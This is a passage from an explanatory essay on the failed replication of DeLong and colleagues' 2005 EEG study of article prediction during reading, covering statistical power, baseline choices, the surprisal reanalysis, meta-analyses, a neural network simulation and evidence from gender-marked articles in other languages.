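An estimate has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which here means at least 1.2 microvolts. The 2005 estimate was about 1.25 microvolts.

If the true effect is 0.29 microvolts, an experiment with 32 readers would have a power of about 7 or 8%, meaning that it would find a significant effect about one time in thirteen. The significant results would all overestimate the size of the effect, because no estimate smaller than 1.2 microvolts can be significant. They would average about 1.5 microvolts, five times the true effect, and about one in ten would show an effect in the wrong direction. If journals mainly publish significant results, we should expect the first published estimate to be exaggerated, even if the researchers did nothing improper.

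None of this proves that it happened in 2005. The published p-value came from ten averages, not from a mixed-effects model, and 1.25 is only an estimate from a graph. Some indirect support comes from Nieuwland, who reports that DeLong and colleagues eventually reanalysed the 2005 single trials in a confidential reply to his team's manuscript, using a similar model and a window from 300 to 500 milliseconds. The article effect was not significant in the 2005 data alone, but it became significant when they added two older data sets from related experiments.

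The nine-laboratory study was also too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. By the same arithmetic, it had about a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.29 microvolts, so its p-value of 0.13 is unsurprising whether or not the effect exists. Vasishth calculated a similar power, and estimated that even in a study this large, significant results would exaggerate the effect by about 60% on average.

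A study would need about 1,140 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 microvolts, because the standard error would have to fall to about 0.10. Vasishth suggested using four times as many participants, or about 1,340, which would give slightly more power. If the true effect is closer to the 0.14 microvolts found with the longer baseline, a study would need roughly 5,000 readers.

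Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they assume that more readers reduce all of the uncertainty. Some of it comes from the sentences, and would remain if a million people read the same 80. If differences between sentences account for more than about 30% of the squared standard error, then no number of readers would be enough, and the experimenters would have to write more sentences. (The same point means that the 2005 standard error may have been a little below 0.62.)

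### The missing fillers and the baseline

In a 2017 commentary on the preprint, DeLong and colleagues questioned whether the British team had carried out the replication properly.

In their commentary, DeLong and colleagues disclosed that their 2005 experiment had included filler sentences, which the replication lacked. According to Nieuwland (2018), in *An attempt to publish a replication attempt in a Nature journal*, they wrote that his team could have avoided the discrepancy by telling them beforehand that a direct replication was planned. This baffled Nieuwland, who said he had stated that purpose when he requested the materials. Whichever account of the correspondence is right, the 2005 paper did not give the information needed to copy the fillers.

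Nieuwland and colleagues argue that the absence of fillers should have strengthened any article effect, not removed it, because without them, readers have more reason to guess the nouns deliberately. DeLong and colleagues had themselves pointed to the fillers as evidence that their readers weren't using such a strategy.

This is a reasonable argument, but there is another possibility. Half of the sentences continued with the less likely article and noun, and there were no fillers to dilute them, so readers may have learned that guessing didn't help. The noun effect doesn't rule this out, because likely nouns are easier to integrate even when readers haven't predicted them. The *eLife* reviewers suggested a useful check, which was to examine whether the effects of cloze changed as people read more of the sentences. The team did not do this, but noted that their data were public and that another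 researcher had already said he would run the analysis.

DeLong and colleagues also attributed the result to poor comprehension, but readers in the replication answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly. The replicators had to write new questions, so they could not compare the scores directly with those from 2005. The article effect did not depend significantly on how accurately a reader answered.

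The objection about baseline correction is easier to assess, because the team could change the baseline without collecting new data. They had used no baseline correction in their copy of the original analysis and a 100-millisecond baseline in the mixed-effects model. Once they learned that the 2005 analysis had used 500 milliseconds, they repeated both analyses with that baseline, and the results moved further from those of 2005. With all the laboratories pooled, none of the 22 electrodes showed a significant positive correlation for the articles. In the mixed-effects model, the slope halved, as the table shows.

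The *eLife* reviewers worried about the baseline for a different reason. If readers predict the noun, some of the relevant brain activity should occur before the article, and subtracting it could distort the signal that follows. In reply, Nieuwland and colleagues ran the mixed-effects model without any baseline and again found no significant effect (p = 0.73), although the data were much noisier. The concern is valid in general but less serious here. Activity that reflects the prediction of "kite" should be the same, on average, whether the next word is "a" or "an", so subtracting it should not remove a difference that begins only when the article appears.

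The original laboratory published its most substantial objection later, in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading* (Urbach, DeLong and colleagues, 2020). The researchers accept that the planned analysis found no effect, and agree that any effect must be relatively small. But they question how much a single average over six electrodes and 300 milliseconds, chosen in advance, can reveal about whether the brain responds to the article at all, because averaging would dilute a response that was brief or slightly later than expected.

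Fixing the analysis beforehand can dilute an effect in this way, though Nieuwland's team chose the window and electrodes to match those where the 2005 paper reported its effect. Examining every moment at every electrode would avoid the dilution but create many more chances to mistake noise for an effect. Nieuwland's team raised the same concern about a reanalysis of their data that found a significant article effect after log-transforming cloze.

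## Reanalyses and pooled estimates

In *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017) argued that both teams had measured expectation on the wrong scale and that cloze should be log-transformed. With that change, they argued, the nine-laboratory recordings contain an article effect. They had worked on neither experiment, and both teams answered their questions.

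### The case for surprisal

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that is certain to appear has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A drop in probability from 1/64 to 1/128 therefore adds as much surprisal as a drop from 1/2 to 1/4, although the first drop is 32 times smaller.

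Yan and colleagues had reasons for preferring this scale. Several studies had found that surprisal predicts how long people spend reading a word, and a few EEG studies had linked it to the N400. One of these, on pairs of related and unrelated words, had found that surprisal predicted the N400 better than probability did. *Strong Prediction* later used surprisal values from language models to explain a range of N400 effects.

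But other accounts hold that processing gets easier in direct proportion to probability. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) describe one such account and say that DeLong and colleagues, among others, had endorsed something like it, at least implicitly. Using surprisal in 2017 was therefore reasonable but not theoretically required.

Yan and colleagues also had a more specific argument, about what a reader's brain might be doing at the article. If the N400 reflects the processing of meaning, then an N400 effect at "an" probably reflects a change in what the reader expects the noun to mean. They measured this change by comparing the probabilities of all the possible nouns before and after the article:

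Bayesian surprise = Σ P(noun | article, context) × log₂ [P(noun | article, context) / P(noun | context)]

The sum runs over the nouns. If the article leaves every probability where it was, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the Bayesian surprise is 0. (Statisticians know the same quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets equals P(article | noun, context) / P(article | context). Substituting this and separating the logarithm gives

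Bayesian surprise = −log₂ P(article | context) + Σ P(noun | article, context) × log₂ P(article | noun, context)

The part before the plus sign is the article's surprisal. The rest is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the Bayesian surprise cannot exceed the surprisal. The two are equal when every noun that is still possible makes the article certain.

An invented example shows how important that condition is. Suppose an indefinite article always follows "to fly", and a reader who has reached that point expects "kite" with a probability of 80%, "drone" with 10% and "airplane" with 10%.

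| What may follow the article | Surprisal of "an" | Bayesian surprise | P("kite") after "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the noun | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 0% |
| An adjective half the time, one in five of them starting with a vowel sound | 2.7 bits | 0.4 bits | 53% |

In the top row, "an" rules out the kite and the drone. In the bottom row, the phrase could still become "an old kite", so "an" is fairly surprising as a word but changes the expected meaning very little. Real English is more like the bottom row. Nieuwland and colleagues estimated that a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only a third of the time, and Yan and colleagues found a range from about 30% in writing to about 70% in speech.

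The approximation is still usable despite this, because a regression only requires the two measures to rise and fall together. Yan and colleagues checked whether they do in large collections of British and American English, using the single word before each noun phrase as the context. Bayesian surprise correlated strongly with surprisal and less strongly with raw probability. Yan and colleagues warn that one word is a crude substitute for a sentence of context, and that using it may exaggerate the correlation.

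Rabovsky (2020) proposed a related explanation in *Change in a probabilistic representation of meaning can account for N400 effects*, using a neural network model whose predictions about meaning shift at the article.

### Eight analyses of the same recordings

Yan and colleagues then repeated the planned analysis of the nine-laboratory data, changing only the predictor from cloze to its logarithm. The effect at the article became significant (p = 0.015), and they report that it held in eight of the nine laboratories. The noun effect, already very strong, became slightly stronger.

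They also reported results for other ways of handling slow changes in voltage, along with the corresponding results for raw cloze from the replication preprint. The table shows the p-values for the article.

| Baseline | Cloze | Log cloze |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| 200 ms | 0.19 | 0.047 |
| 500 ms | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 100 ms, with slow drift filtered out | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Taking logarithms lowers the p-value in every row. Correcting more thoroughly for drift raises it in both columns. The two significant results come from the two shortest baselines without the filter. A real response to the article should not depend much on how an analyst removes activity that preceded it, although filtering can also remove some of the signal.

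Nieuwland and colleagues replied in their published paper, and their strongest point came from the placebo test, which measured the slope before the article appeared, when readers had no article to respond to. The p-value for that slope was 0.18 with raw cloze and 0.058 with log cloze. Much of the gain from the log transformation after the article was also present before it. When the p-values are converted to test statistics, the transformation increased the statistic after the article by about 60% and the one before it by about 40%.

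Yan and colleagues suspected that the reason was the articles nobody had written. A fifth of the articles in the replication had a cloze probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they had to replace these zeros with small positive numbers. They used a standard method that adds one to each count. Suppose an analyst adds two imaginary volunteers to the 44 real ones, one who wrote the article and one who did not. The article's surprisal is then 5.5 bits if no real volunteer wrote it, 4.5 if one did, 1 if half did, and almost 0 if all did.

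On this scale, the difference between no volunteers giving an article and a single student in Edinburgh giving it is as large as the difference between half the volunteers and all of them. Adding half a volunteer to each count instead of a whole one would widen the gap between zero and one from 1 bit to 1.6. Yan and colleagues recognised this weakness. They noted that reliable estimates for unlikely words might take thousands of volunteers, and recommended collecting many more responses in future studies.

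When Nieuwland's team removed the zero-cloze articles (those that nobody wrote in the cloze test) from the log analysis, the slope reversed, so that more expected articles produced more negative voltages. Under the surprisal account, the least expected words have the largest effects, so removing them would naturally weaken the slope somewhat, but a reversal is harder to explain. The significant result seems to rest on a contrast between the zero-cloze articles and all the others, and those two sets of sentences may differ in ways unrelated to predicting a noun.

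Taking the logarithm did not raise the test statistic in every laboratory. In another data set, with 124 people from three earlier experiments, it neither raised the statistic nor improved the model's fit. Nieuwland and colleagues add that nobody knows whether it would strengthen or weaken the original 2005 result.

Yan and colleagues ran this analysis first and say it was their only post-hoc one, apart from the variations in baseline and filtering. That rules out a search through dozens of transformations. But they chose it after seeing that raw cloze had narrowly missed significance in the predicted direction. They would have had much less reason to try the logarithm if raw cloze had been significant, and the p-value of 0.015 is not adjusted for this data-dependent choice. They corrected for multiple comparisons, but the simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by the number of tests,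 would keep the result significant for at most three tests.

An analysis can have good theoretical support and still produce a result that is due to noise, so none of this makes surprisal wrong. Yan and colleagues called it premature to conclude that the recordings contain no evidence of anticipation, and they left open whether their own effect would survive further scrutiny.

### Three experiments from the original laboratory

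In a 2020 *PNAS* paper, Urbach and colleagues recovered the single-trial recordings from the laboratory's 2005 experiment and pooled them with two follow-up experiments that DeLong had run by 2010. The three experiments had 88 readers (32, 32 and 24) and yielded 12,043 usable article trials. The follow-ups used many more sentences, which filled gaps in the original range of cloze values.

Urbach and colleagues chose these experiments because they tested healthy young adults reading two words per second, as in 2005 and in the replication. This excluded the faster experiment and one with older readers, and the laboratory had not seen the effect in either. The selection criteria are sensible, but the researchers already knew the results of all the experiments. They say so, and for that reason they did not treat their analysis as a significance test at p < 0.05.

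Instead of averaging over a window, they fitted a mixed-effects model every 8 milliseconds at each of 26 electrodes, from 1.5 seconds before the article to 1.5 seconds after it. At every point they compared a model that included the article's cloze probability with one that left it out, using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

Here K is the number of parameters in the model and L is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameters. A lower AIC is better. They counted a difference of more than 4 as substantial evidence for including cloze. Since cloze adds one parameter, it has to raise 2 ln L by more than 6 to meet this threshold, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.014 for a single comparison.

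By that standard, roughly one comparison in 70 would favour cloze by chance. The 1.5 seconds before the article alone contain nearly 4,900 comparisons, so about 70 would do so there by chance, and these would tend to cluster because neighbouring electrodes and moments share much of their signal. A few scattered crossings are therefore not evidence of an effect, and Urbach and colleagues relied on the overall pattern across electrodes and time. Differences above 4 were rare before the article. From about 300 milliseconds after it, they became systematic over the back of the head on both sides and peaked at around 400 milliseconds, where and when an N400 effect should occur. Higher cloze went with more positive voltage.

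The absence of an effect before the article is the best evidence in the paper, because it is a kind of placebo test that the nine-laboratory data did not clearly pass. The test is slightly easier to pass than it looks, because before fitting the models, Urbach and colleagues subtracted each trial's average voltage over the 1.5 seconds preceding the article. The slopes in that period therefore had to average about zero. A steady drift would still have appeared as a slope that climbed throughout the period, and they saw none.

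They also checked for other problems with the result. The pattern remained after they removed the 5% of trials with the most extreme values. They considered whether people simply tended to continue the sentences with low article cloze without an indefinite article, for example with "kites" or "the kite". The two measures were correlated (−0.26), but too weakly to account for the effect.

The models allowed the effect of cloze to differ between readers but not between sentences, because versions that allowed both often failed to fit properly. Nieuwland's team had included the variation between sentences, and leaving it out can make the estimates look more certain than they are. Using 320 sentence beginnings instead of 80 reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

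Of the three experiments, the first follow-up showed the pattern fairly clearly. The pattern was weaker in the second, where some differences also appeared before the article. In the 2005 data, models that included cloze did better at irregular intervals throughout the three seconds, with no obvious change when the article appeared. Urbach and colleagues conclude that this experiment on its own provides no clear evidence of a response to the article. That is unsurprising for a small effect, since the experiment had less than half as many trials as either of the others. Still, under the laboratory's own preferred analysis, the famous 2005 recordings do not support the conclusion originally drawn from them.

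The reported location of the effect in those recordings has also changed. In 2005, DeLong and colleagues placed it over the middle and back of the head. Yan and colleagues point to a 2012 paper in which DeLong and three others searched the same data more flexibly and found a significant effect between 254 and 357 milliseconds, which was largest towards the front of the head.

### The estimates on one scale

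Urbach and colleagues give their slopes in microvolts per standard deviation of cloze, while Nieuwland's team give theirs in microvolts across the full cloze range, from 0 to 100%. The standard deviation of cloze in the pooled experiments was 0.389, so dividing Urbach's slopes by 0.389 converts them to Nieuwland's scale. At the electrodes with the largest effects, slopes of 0.19 and 0.30 microvolts per standard deviation become about 0.5 and 0.8 microvolts across the full range.

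These are the highest values anywhere on the scalp, whereas Nieuwland's team averaged over six electrodes. The table therefore also gives a plain average of the slopes that Urbach and colleagues report for their eight central and parietal electrodes (the middle of the head and the area just behind it), which cover roughly the same region as Nieuwland's six. All the figures from Urbach and colleagues in the table use a 500-millisecond baseline, but they were similar with a 100-millisecond baseline.

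| Source | Window after the article | Electrodes | Effect over the full range of cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong and colleagues, read from a graph | 200–500 ms | Cz | 1.25 µV |
| Nieuwland and colleagues, 100 ms baseline | 200–500 ms | average of six | 0.29 µV |
| Nieuwland and colleagues, 500 ms baseline | 200–500 ms | average of six | 0.14 µV |
| Urbach and colleagues | 200–500 ms | average of eight | 0.34 µV |
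| Urbach and colleagues | 200–500 ms | largest | 0.5 µV |
| Urbach and colleagues | 300–500 ms | average of eight | 0.55 µV |
| Urbach and colleagues | 300–500 ms | largest | 0.8 µV |

In the same window and a similar region, the original laboratory's estimate is 0.34 microvolts and the replication's is 0.14 or 0.29. The estimate of 0.34 is less precise because it comes from half as many trials, so the estimates do not really conflict. All are far below 1.25 microvolts.

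The larger figures come from starting the window at 300 milliseconds and choosing the electrodes with the largest slope. Urbach and colleagues may well be right that the earlier window dilutes the response. But they used the same recordings to find where and when the effect was largest and to measure it. Noise affects which electrode shows the largest effect, so the value at that electrode will usually be too high. An effect of 0.8 microvolts would probably be smaller in new data.

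Differences in design could explain some of the remaining discrepancy. Urbach and colleagues suggest that using more sentences in their follow-ups and presenting each item in two parts made a small effect easier to detect. Yan and colleagues examined the 116 filler sentences in the 2005 experiment and could not tell whether they would have strengthened or weakened the effect. Half of the fillers ended unexpectedly, as when bakers sliced pizza instead of bread, so readers in 2005 encountered more unexpected words overall and may have learned to predict less. But none of those words followed "a" or "an", and other fillers used the articles where no particular noun was likely. A smaller share of the articles in 2005 therefore contradicted a strong expectation, which could have made the article effect larger.

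### Pooling across laboratories and languages

Combining experiments by different groups can also give a more precise answer. *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?* (Nicenboim, Vasishth and Rösler, 2020) does this and adds a new experiment in German, where articles can reveal the gender of the coming noun. For example, "a kite" as the object of a verb is "einen Drachen", with a masculine article, while a feminine noun would need "eine".

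They recorded 120 readers, nearly four times as many as in the 2005 experiment. Neither their preregistered analyses nor their later ones gave conclusive evidence for or against an effect, although the voltage was more negative when the gender was less expected, as predicted. They noticed that recent replication attempts, including the one in nine laboratories, had also shown an effect in the predicted direction that was too uncertain to count as a finding.

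Several inconclusive results can give clearer evidence when pooled. Suppose three independent experiments each estimate an effect of 0.3 microvolts with a standard error of 0.2. Each has a p-value of 0.13, so someone who only counted significant results would record three failures. But if the experiments measure the same effect, the standard error of their average is 0.2 / √3 ≈ 0.12, and the combined p-value is about 0.01.

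Nicenboim and colleagues did not assume that every experiment measures the same effect. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each experiment has its own true effect, θⱼ, and these vary around an overall average:

estimateⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, SEⱼ²), θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The analyst estimates μ, the average true effect, and τ, how much the true effects differ between experiments. The larger τ is, the less a single huge experiment can dominate the average. In the Bayesian version, the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each and updates those ranges with each data set.

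One group of researchers pooled their own recordings with the public data from the recent replication attempts and found a "relatively clear but very small effect" in the direction expected if readers pre-activate the noun. Leaving out the first published experiments helped, because early significant results tend to overestimate effects, whereas the replicators had made their data public regardless of the outcome.

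The average combines experiments on gender with experiments on "a" and "an", so a positive average does not show that readers predict the sounds of words. Pooling also cannot remove an error that the experiments share. If slow changes in voltage added a little to the slope in several laboratories, as the placebo test suggests they may have done in the British data, the pooled estimate would be more precise but still too high.

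The meta-analysis does not separately confirm what others had found, because it includes the nine-laboratory recordings that Yan and colleagues had already used, as had Vasishth in his earlier calculation. The evidence from San Diego is independent of those recordings, but it includes the experiment that started the dispute.

More recent research has looked for predicted word forms without using articles. Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023) recorded EEG while people read sentences that strongly suggested a particular word, and compared the patterns of activity across pairs of sentences just before that word appeared. In some pairs, the expected words had related meanings, such as "loan" and the financial "bank". In others, they had the same form but different meanings, such as a financial bank and a river bank. The researchers reported signs that readers had activated the form as well as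 the meaning. This is evidence about the broader claim that people predict word forms, at least when the context is highly constraining. It does not estimate the article effect or show that prediction gradually weakens as a word becomes less likely.

### What an exploratory analysis can establish

The two sides are now much closer than their papers' titles suggest. Urbach and colleagues accept that the 2005 correlation could have been a statistical accident, and that correlations between averages are a poor basis for conclusions. Nieuwland and colleagues accept that the effect is more likely to be positive than zero or negative. Every estimate since 2017 has been small. The two groups still disagree about whether the article causes the effect, and whether an effect this small can support the theory that readers routinely predict the sounds of words.

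The analyses by Yan and colleagues and by Urbach and colleagues are both exploratory, but they support different conclusions. Yan and colleagues' analysis shows that one reasonable change was enough to produce a significant result in the replication data, and the table of eight p-values shows how easily other reasonable changes make it disappear. With enough defensible options for the predictor, baseline, filter, window and electrodes, some combination will probably produce an effect in either direction. Someone who hoped for a null result could likewise have chosen the 500-millisecond baseline and raw cloze, and defended both.

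Urbach and colleagues make a more specific claim, which is easier to prove wrong. They propose that readers' brain responses differ by perhaps half a microvolt across the full range of cloze, over the back of the head, between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the article. Their data cannot confirm this because the claim came from those data, but other data could. The recordings from the 334 British readers are all public, and if the shorter window is no noisier than the original one, they would be enough to detect an effect of 0.55 microvolts about 80% of the time.

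A researcher could preregister that test, specifying the electrodes, the baseline and the treatment of zero-cloze articles, and requiring that the same analysis show no effect in the period before the article. It would be best to test new readers, because so many people have already examined the British recordings that it is hard to choose an analysis without knowing roughly what it will show.

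## What an effect at the article would show

Suppose new recordings settled the dispute by showing that readers who expect a kite do respond differently to "an". Because the response comes before the noun, these readers must already have been expecting something. But the response would not show that they had activated the sound of "kite".

Yan and colleagues describe the chain of predictions that the usual interpretation assumes. The beginning of the sentence suggests an event, and the event suggests what the boy is flying. This activates the meaning of "kite", which activates the word's form, which in turn activates the matching article, "a". If "an" then appears, readers may have to revise their prediction of the article, the noun's form or the noun's meaning, and any of these revisions could change the voltage.

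Even if readers revise a prediction about the noun's form, they may be revising its spelling rather than its sound. A noun's first letter usually calls for the same article as its first sound. "An hour" and "a uniform" are exceptions, but Yan and colleagues note that the 2005 sentences contained no such nouns. Readers who had activated the letter "k" would therefore have responded in the same way as readers who had activated the sound.

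### Predicting the article itself

DeLong and colleagues believed that readers predict articles as well as nouns. On their account, readers predict "a" because they predict "kite", but a reader could also predict "a" without predicting the noun.

If an indefinite article comes next, its form depends only on the word after it. The probability of "an" is therefore a sum:

P(an | context) = Σ P(w | context), over all words w that begin with a vowel sound

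Here P(w | context) is the probability that w comes directly after the article. Some invented values for the breezy-day sentence show how this works.

| Word after the article | Probability | Article it needs |
|---|---|---|
| kite | 0.80 | a |
| other words that begin with a consonant sound | 0.12 | a |
| airplane | 0.05 | an |
| other words that begin with a vowel sound | 0.03 | an |

The probability of "an" is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, and the probability of "a" is 0.92. (In a real cloze test both would be a little lower, because some people would write "his kite" or "kites".)

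Two different systems could produce a reader's response. The first activates every word in the table, including its first sound, in proportion to the word's probability. It then adds the probabilities of the words that begin with a vowel sound and gets 0.08. The second stores only the number 0.08, because "an" has appeared about that often in similar places, and has no information about kites or airplanes.

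If the response to an article depends only on the article's probability, the two systems will respond identically. Both assign a surprisal of 3.6 bits to "an" and 0.1 bits to "a", and any other function of the probability would also give them equal responses. The same is true of every other sentence, so a graph of brain responses against article cloze would have the same slope for both. Even a perfect measurement of the gradient that DeLong and colleagues reported could not distinguish a system that predicts nouns from one that predicts only articles.

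Once "an" has appeared, the system with the full list can drop "kite" and raise the probability of "airplane" from 5% to about 63% (0.05 / 0.08), while the system with one number has no nouns to update. An experiment that measures only the response to the article will miss this difference, because it concerns the noun.

It is hard to believe that readers have expectations about the article but none about the noun. Some articles do follow from the words just before them, as in "once upon a", but "to fly" could precede either "a kite" or "an airplane". To favour "a" here, a reader has to use the breeze and the boy mentioned earlier in the sentence, and it would be odd to learn what these imply about articles without learning what they imply about nouns. It is more plausible that readers expect a kite because of the sentence's meaning and separately expect "a" because it has often followed similar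 contexts, without the sound of "kite" connecting the two expectations.

Yan and colleagues mention that the context could be directly associated with the article, but they note that an indefinite article has very little meaning. It is therefore unclear why a wrong prediction about one should affect the N400, which researchers associate with meaning. A conflict over a word's form would more likely produce an earlier response, perhaps in a different place on the scalp.

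This objection holds only if we know that the article effect is an N400 effect. The usual measurement window opens at 200 milliseconds, early enough to include some responses to a word's form. The evidence about location is also mixed. In the 2012 reanalysis of the original recordings, the effect was early and towards the front of the head, which fits a conflict over form. Urbach and colleagues, however, found it in their pooled data at the back of the head around 400 milliseconds, which fits a change in meaning.

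### A change in the expected meaning

Another possibility is that "an" changes what readers expect the boy to be flying. This reasoning motivated the use of Bayesian surprise, and Rabovsky simulated the process with a small neural network called the Sentence Gestalt model.

The network has one input unit for each word in its vocabulary. Switching on a word's unit updates an internal state, a list of numbers that represents the event described so far. A second part of the network uses this state to produce answers to questions about the event, such as who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to. Its output units stand for features of meaning, such as "person" or "can grow", and none stands for a letter, a sound or an article.

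Rabovsky trained ten copies of the network, each on 800,000 artificial sentences such as "The man waters a pine", paired with descriptions of the events. After every word, the network had to answer questions about the whole event, including parts the sentence had not reached yet, and training adjusted its connections to reduce its errors. Before the object appears, the network makes the smallest errors on average if it gives each possible object a strength equal to its probability. It therefore learns to predict, although nobody built in a separate mechanism for prediction.

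Ten of the verbs had two possible objects, one with a 70% probability and the other with 30%, and the two always needed different articles. In this artificial world, for example, a man who waters something waters a pine 70% of the time and an oak 30% of the time. The noun always came directly after the article. Each article went with likely objects as often as with unlikely ones, so neither article was favored overall.

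To simulate the N400, Rabovsky added up the changes in the state between the verb and the article:

simulated N400 = Σ |sᵢ(after the article) − sᵢ(after the verb)|

where sᵢ is the activation of unit i. The probabilities of the two trees give an idea of why this measure should be larger for "an". After "waters", they are 0.7 for the pine and 0.3 for the oak. If "a" appears, the pine rises to 1 and the oak falls to 0, a total change of 0.6. If "an" appears, the pine falls to 0 and the oak rises to 1, a total change of 1.4.

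The results went the same way, although the network's state is not a list of these two probabilities and the network does not adjust them perfectly. Less likely articles produced reliably larger changes. The standardised difference (the gap between the averages divided by the typical variation) was 1.87, compared with 2.71 for nouns in an earlier simulation. The network thus reproduced two findings from the 2005 experiment, an article effect and a larger noun effect. It did so by using "an" as evidence about trees, without activating the form of any word it had not yet received.

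This does not show that readers make no use of a noun's sound. The network could learn separately which article went with each of a small number of objects, whereas English speakers know a general rule and can choose the right article for a noun they have just learned. But they may not apply the rule in advance while reading, because they have seen "a kite" often enough to associate the article with the object directly. Rabovsky claims only that the article effect does not require readers to predict word forms, and adds that they may still do so and that the evidence might appear in earlier brain responses.

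Much of the 2005 conclusion would survive this explanation. The state changes more at "an" only because it already favoured the pine, so an effect of this kind would still be evidence that readers anticipate meanings, and perhaps that they do so by degrees. The part about sound would lose its support, and with it the argument that readers predict by silently using their speaking system. (That argument was already incomplete. Yan and colleagues point out that reading and speaking could draw on the same knowledge of words, in which case a reader could predict a form without preparing to say it.)

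### "An old kite"

The simulation had an artificial advantage, because the noun always came right after the article. In English, another word often comes between them, as in "an old kite", so "an" does not rule out a kite.

A noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about 33% of the time, so Ito and colleagues argue that readers would gain little by using the article to check a predicted noun. If the probabilities in the table apply to the noun wherever it comes in the phrase, and one in five of the words that can come before it begins with a vowel sound, then "an" lowers the probability of "kite" only from 80% to 67%, and "a" raises it to 83%. If the response to an article reflects a change in expected meaning, it should be small, and it would not be surprising if an experiment failed to detect it.

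Rabovsky simulated an extreme case by putting an adjective before the noun in every training sentence. One adjective always followed "a" and the other always followed "an", as in "a new pine" and "an old pine". Each adjective appeared equally often with every object, so the article carried no information about the object, and the article effect vanished (p = 0.94). The network still anticipated the object at the verb. An experimenter who saw only the network's response to the articles would wrongly conclude that it predicted nothing.

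Nieuwland and colleagues describe two ways in which the same could happen with people. Readers may expect "kite" to appear soon without expecting it to be the very next word, so "an" doesn't contradict their prediction. Or they may expect "kite" next and, on reaching "an", expect it one word later instead. They would then have changed their prediction of the noun's position but not its identity, and a change of position may not affect the N400.

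In both cases, readers could have activated "kite" in full, including its first sound, and still shown no article effect. The nine-laboratory result therefore weakens the best-known evidence that readers predict sounds, but it is not evidence that they don't. Nieuwland and colleagues agree that their results do not rule out the pre-activation of sounds.

However, position may not explain everything. The 33% is an average over all kinds of sentences, and the ones in these experiments were unusual. Given the breezy-day sentence up to "fly a", 89% of volunteers wrote "kite" as the next word. People completing sentences may leave out adjectives that they would include in ordinary writing, but the percentage suggests that "kite" was the next word they had in mind. The noun also followed the article directly in all 80 sentences of the replication, and Nieuwland and colleagues acknowledge that this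 made it particularly easy to predict the next word's first sound. A reader who adapted to the experiment would have learned within a few minutes that "an" ruled out "kite". Position could explain the missing effect only if lifelong reading habits outweighed that experience.

Comparing languages is one way to test this. Rabovsky predicts a larger article effect in a language whose articles depend on the next sound but whose adjectives come after the noun.

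### Words that do rule out a noun

Unlike "a" and "an", articles that mark grammatical gender depend on the noun even when adjectives come between the article and the noun. In Spanish, "el" goes with a masculine noun and "la" with a feminine one, so a reader who expects a feminine noun and sees "el" can abandon that noun at once. If readers do predict nouns, and "a" and "an" are just poor clues to them, gender-marked articles should produce larger and more consistent effects.

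The results have been less consistent than that, and Fleur, Flecken and colleagues review several of them in *Definitely saw it coming?*. In two Spanish experiments published in 2003, Wicha and colleagues replaced some of the nouns with drawings, and articles of the wrong gender produced a larger N400. When Wicha, Moreno and Kutas (2004) used only written sentences, the wrong articles produced a P600, a later positive wave that often follows a grammatical error. Wicha and her co-authors took this as a sign that readers treated the article as failing to agree with a noun they had not yet seen.

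That would be strong evidence of prediction, but the effect may have another explanation. Ito and colleagues point out that the participants in these experiments also read many nonsensical or ungrammatical sentences. An unexpected article could have warned them that another such sentence was coming. Most later experiments with written Spanish sentences have found effects closer to an N400.

Dutch adjectives have produced even more varied results. After the indefinite article, an adjective takes the ending "-e" before a noun of common gender but not before a neuter noun, so a big bookcase is "een grote boekenkast" and a big painting is "een groot schilderij". Van Berkum and colleagues (2005) played people short stories that led them to expect a particular noun, followed by an adjective whose ending was right or wrong for that noun. Three later experiments used the same kind of contrast, including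 the preregistered replication in *Anticipating words during spoken discourse comprehension* (Nieuwland, Arkhipova and Rodríguez-Gómez, 2020).

| Experiment | Presentation | Voltage after an adjective of the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Van Berkum and colleagues, 2005 | spoken | more positive, 50–250 ms after the ending began |
| Otten, Nieuwland and Van Berkum, 2007 | spoken | more negative at the right front, 300–600 ms after the adjective began |
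| Otten and Van Berkum, 2008 | written | more negative, 900–1,200 ms after the adjective began |
| Nieuwland and colleagues, 2020 | spoken | slightly more negative at the back |

The replication tested 187 people and used twice as many stories as the original. Its effect was small and had the opposite polarity to the one reported in 2005, and Bayes factors did not support it. The effects at the nouns did replicate, so the listeners were following the stories and the recordings could detect a response to an unexpected noun.

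Counting all four rows as evidence that listeners predict nouns is a very loose standard. If either a positive or a negative wave counts, early or late, at the front or back of the scalp, then noise will often produce a qualifying effect. The replicators warn about this risk and also ask whether Dutch listeners consistently use these endings to adjust their predictions.

The evidence from Dutch articles has similar problems. In 2009, Otten and Van Berkum found a negative wave when readers who expected "de ketting" (the necklace) saw the neuter article "het", even though several words still separated the article from the noun. Another team repeated the experiment with 58 readers and similar stories. The difference was in the same direction but not significant, and a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether there was an effect of the original size or none. Fleur and colleagues add that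 in both experiments the voltages began to separate as soon as the article appeared. That is too early for a brain response to the word, so slow drift may have contributed to the difference, as it may have with "a" and "an".

Gender is also a less certain clue in Dutch than in Spanish. Every plural noun takes "de" and every singular diminutive takes "het", so a reader who expects "het boek" (the book) and sees "de" may only have to switch to "de boeken" (the books). The expected meaning would hardly change. Gender should still, in principle, be more informative than "a" and "an", but the evidence so far does not establish that its effects are larger. Rabovsky notes that the meta-analysis by Nicenboim and colleagues could not settle the question, partly because it left out the early Spanish experiments.

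### Separating the article from the noun

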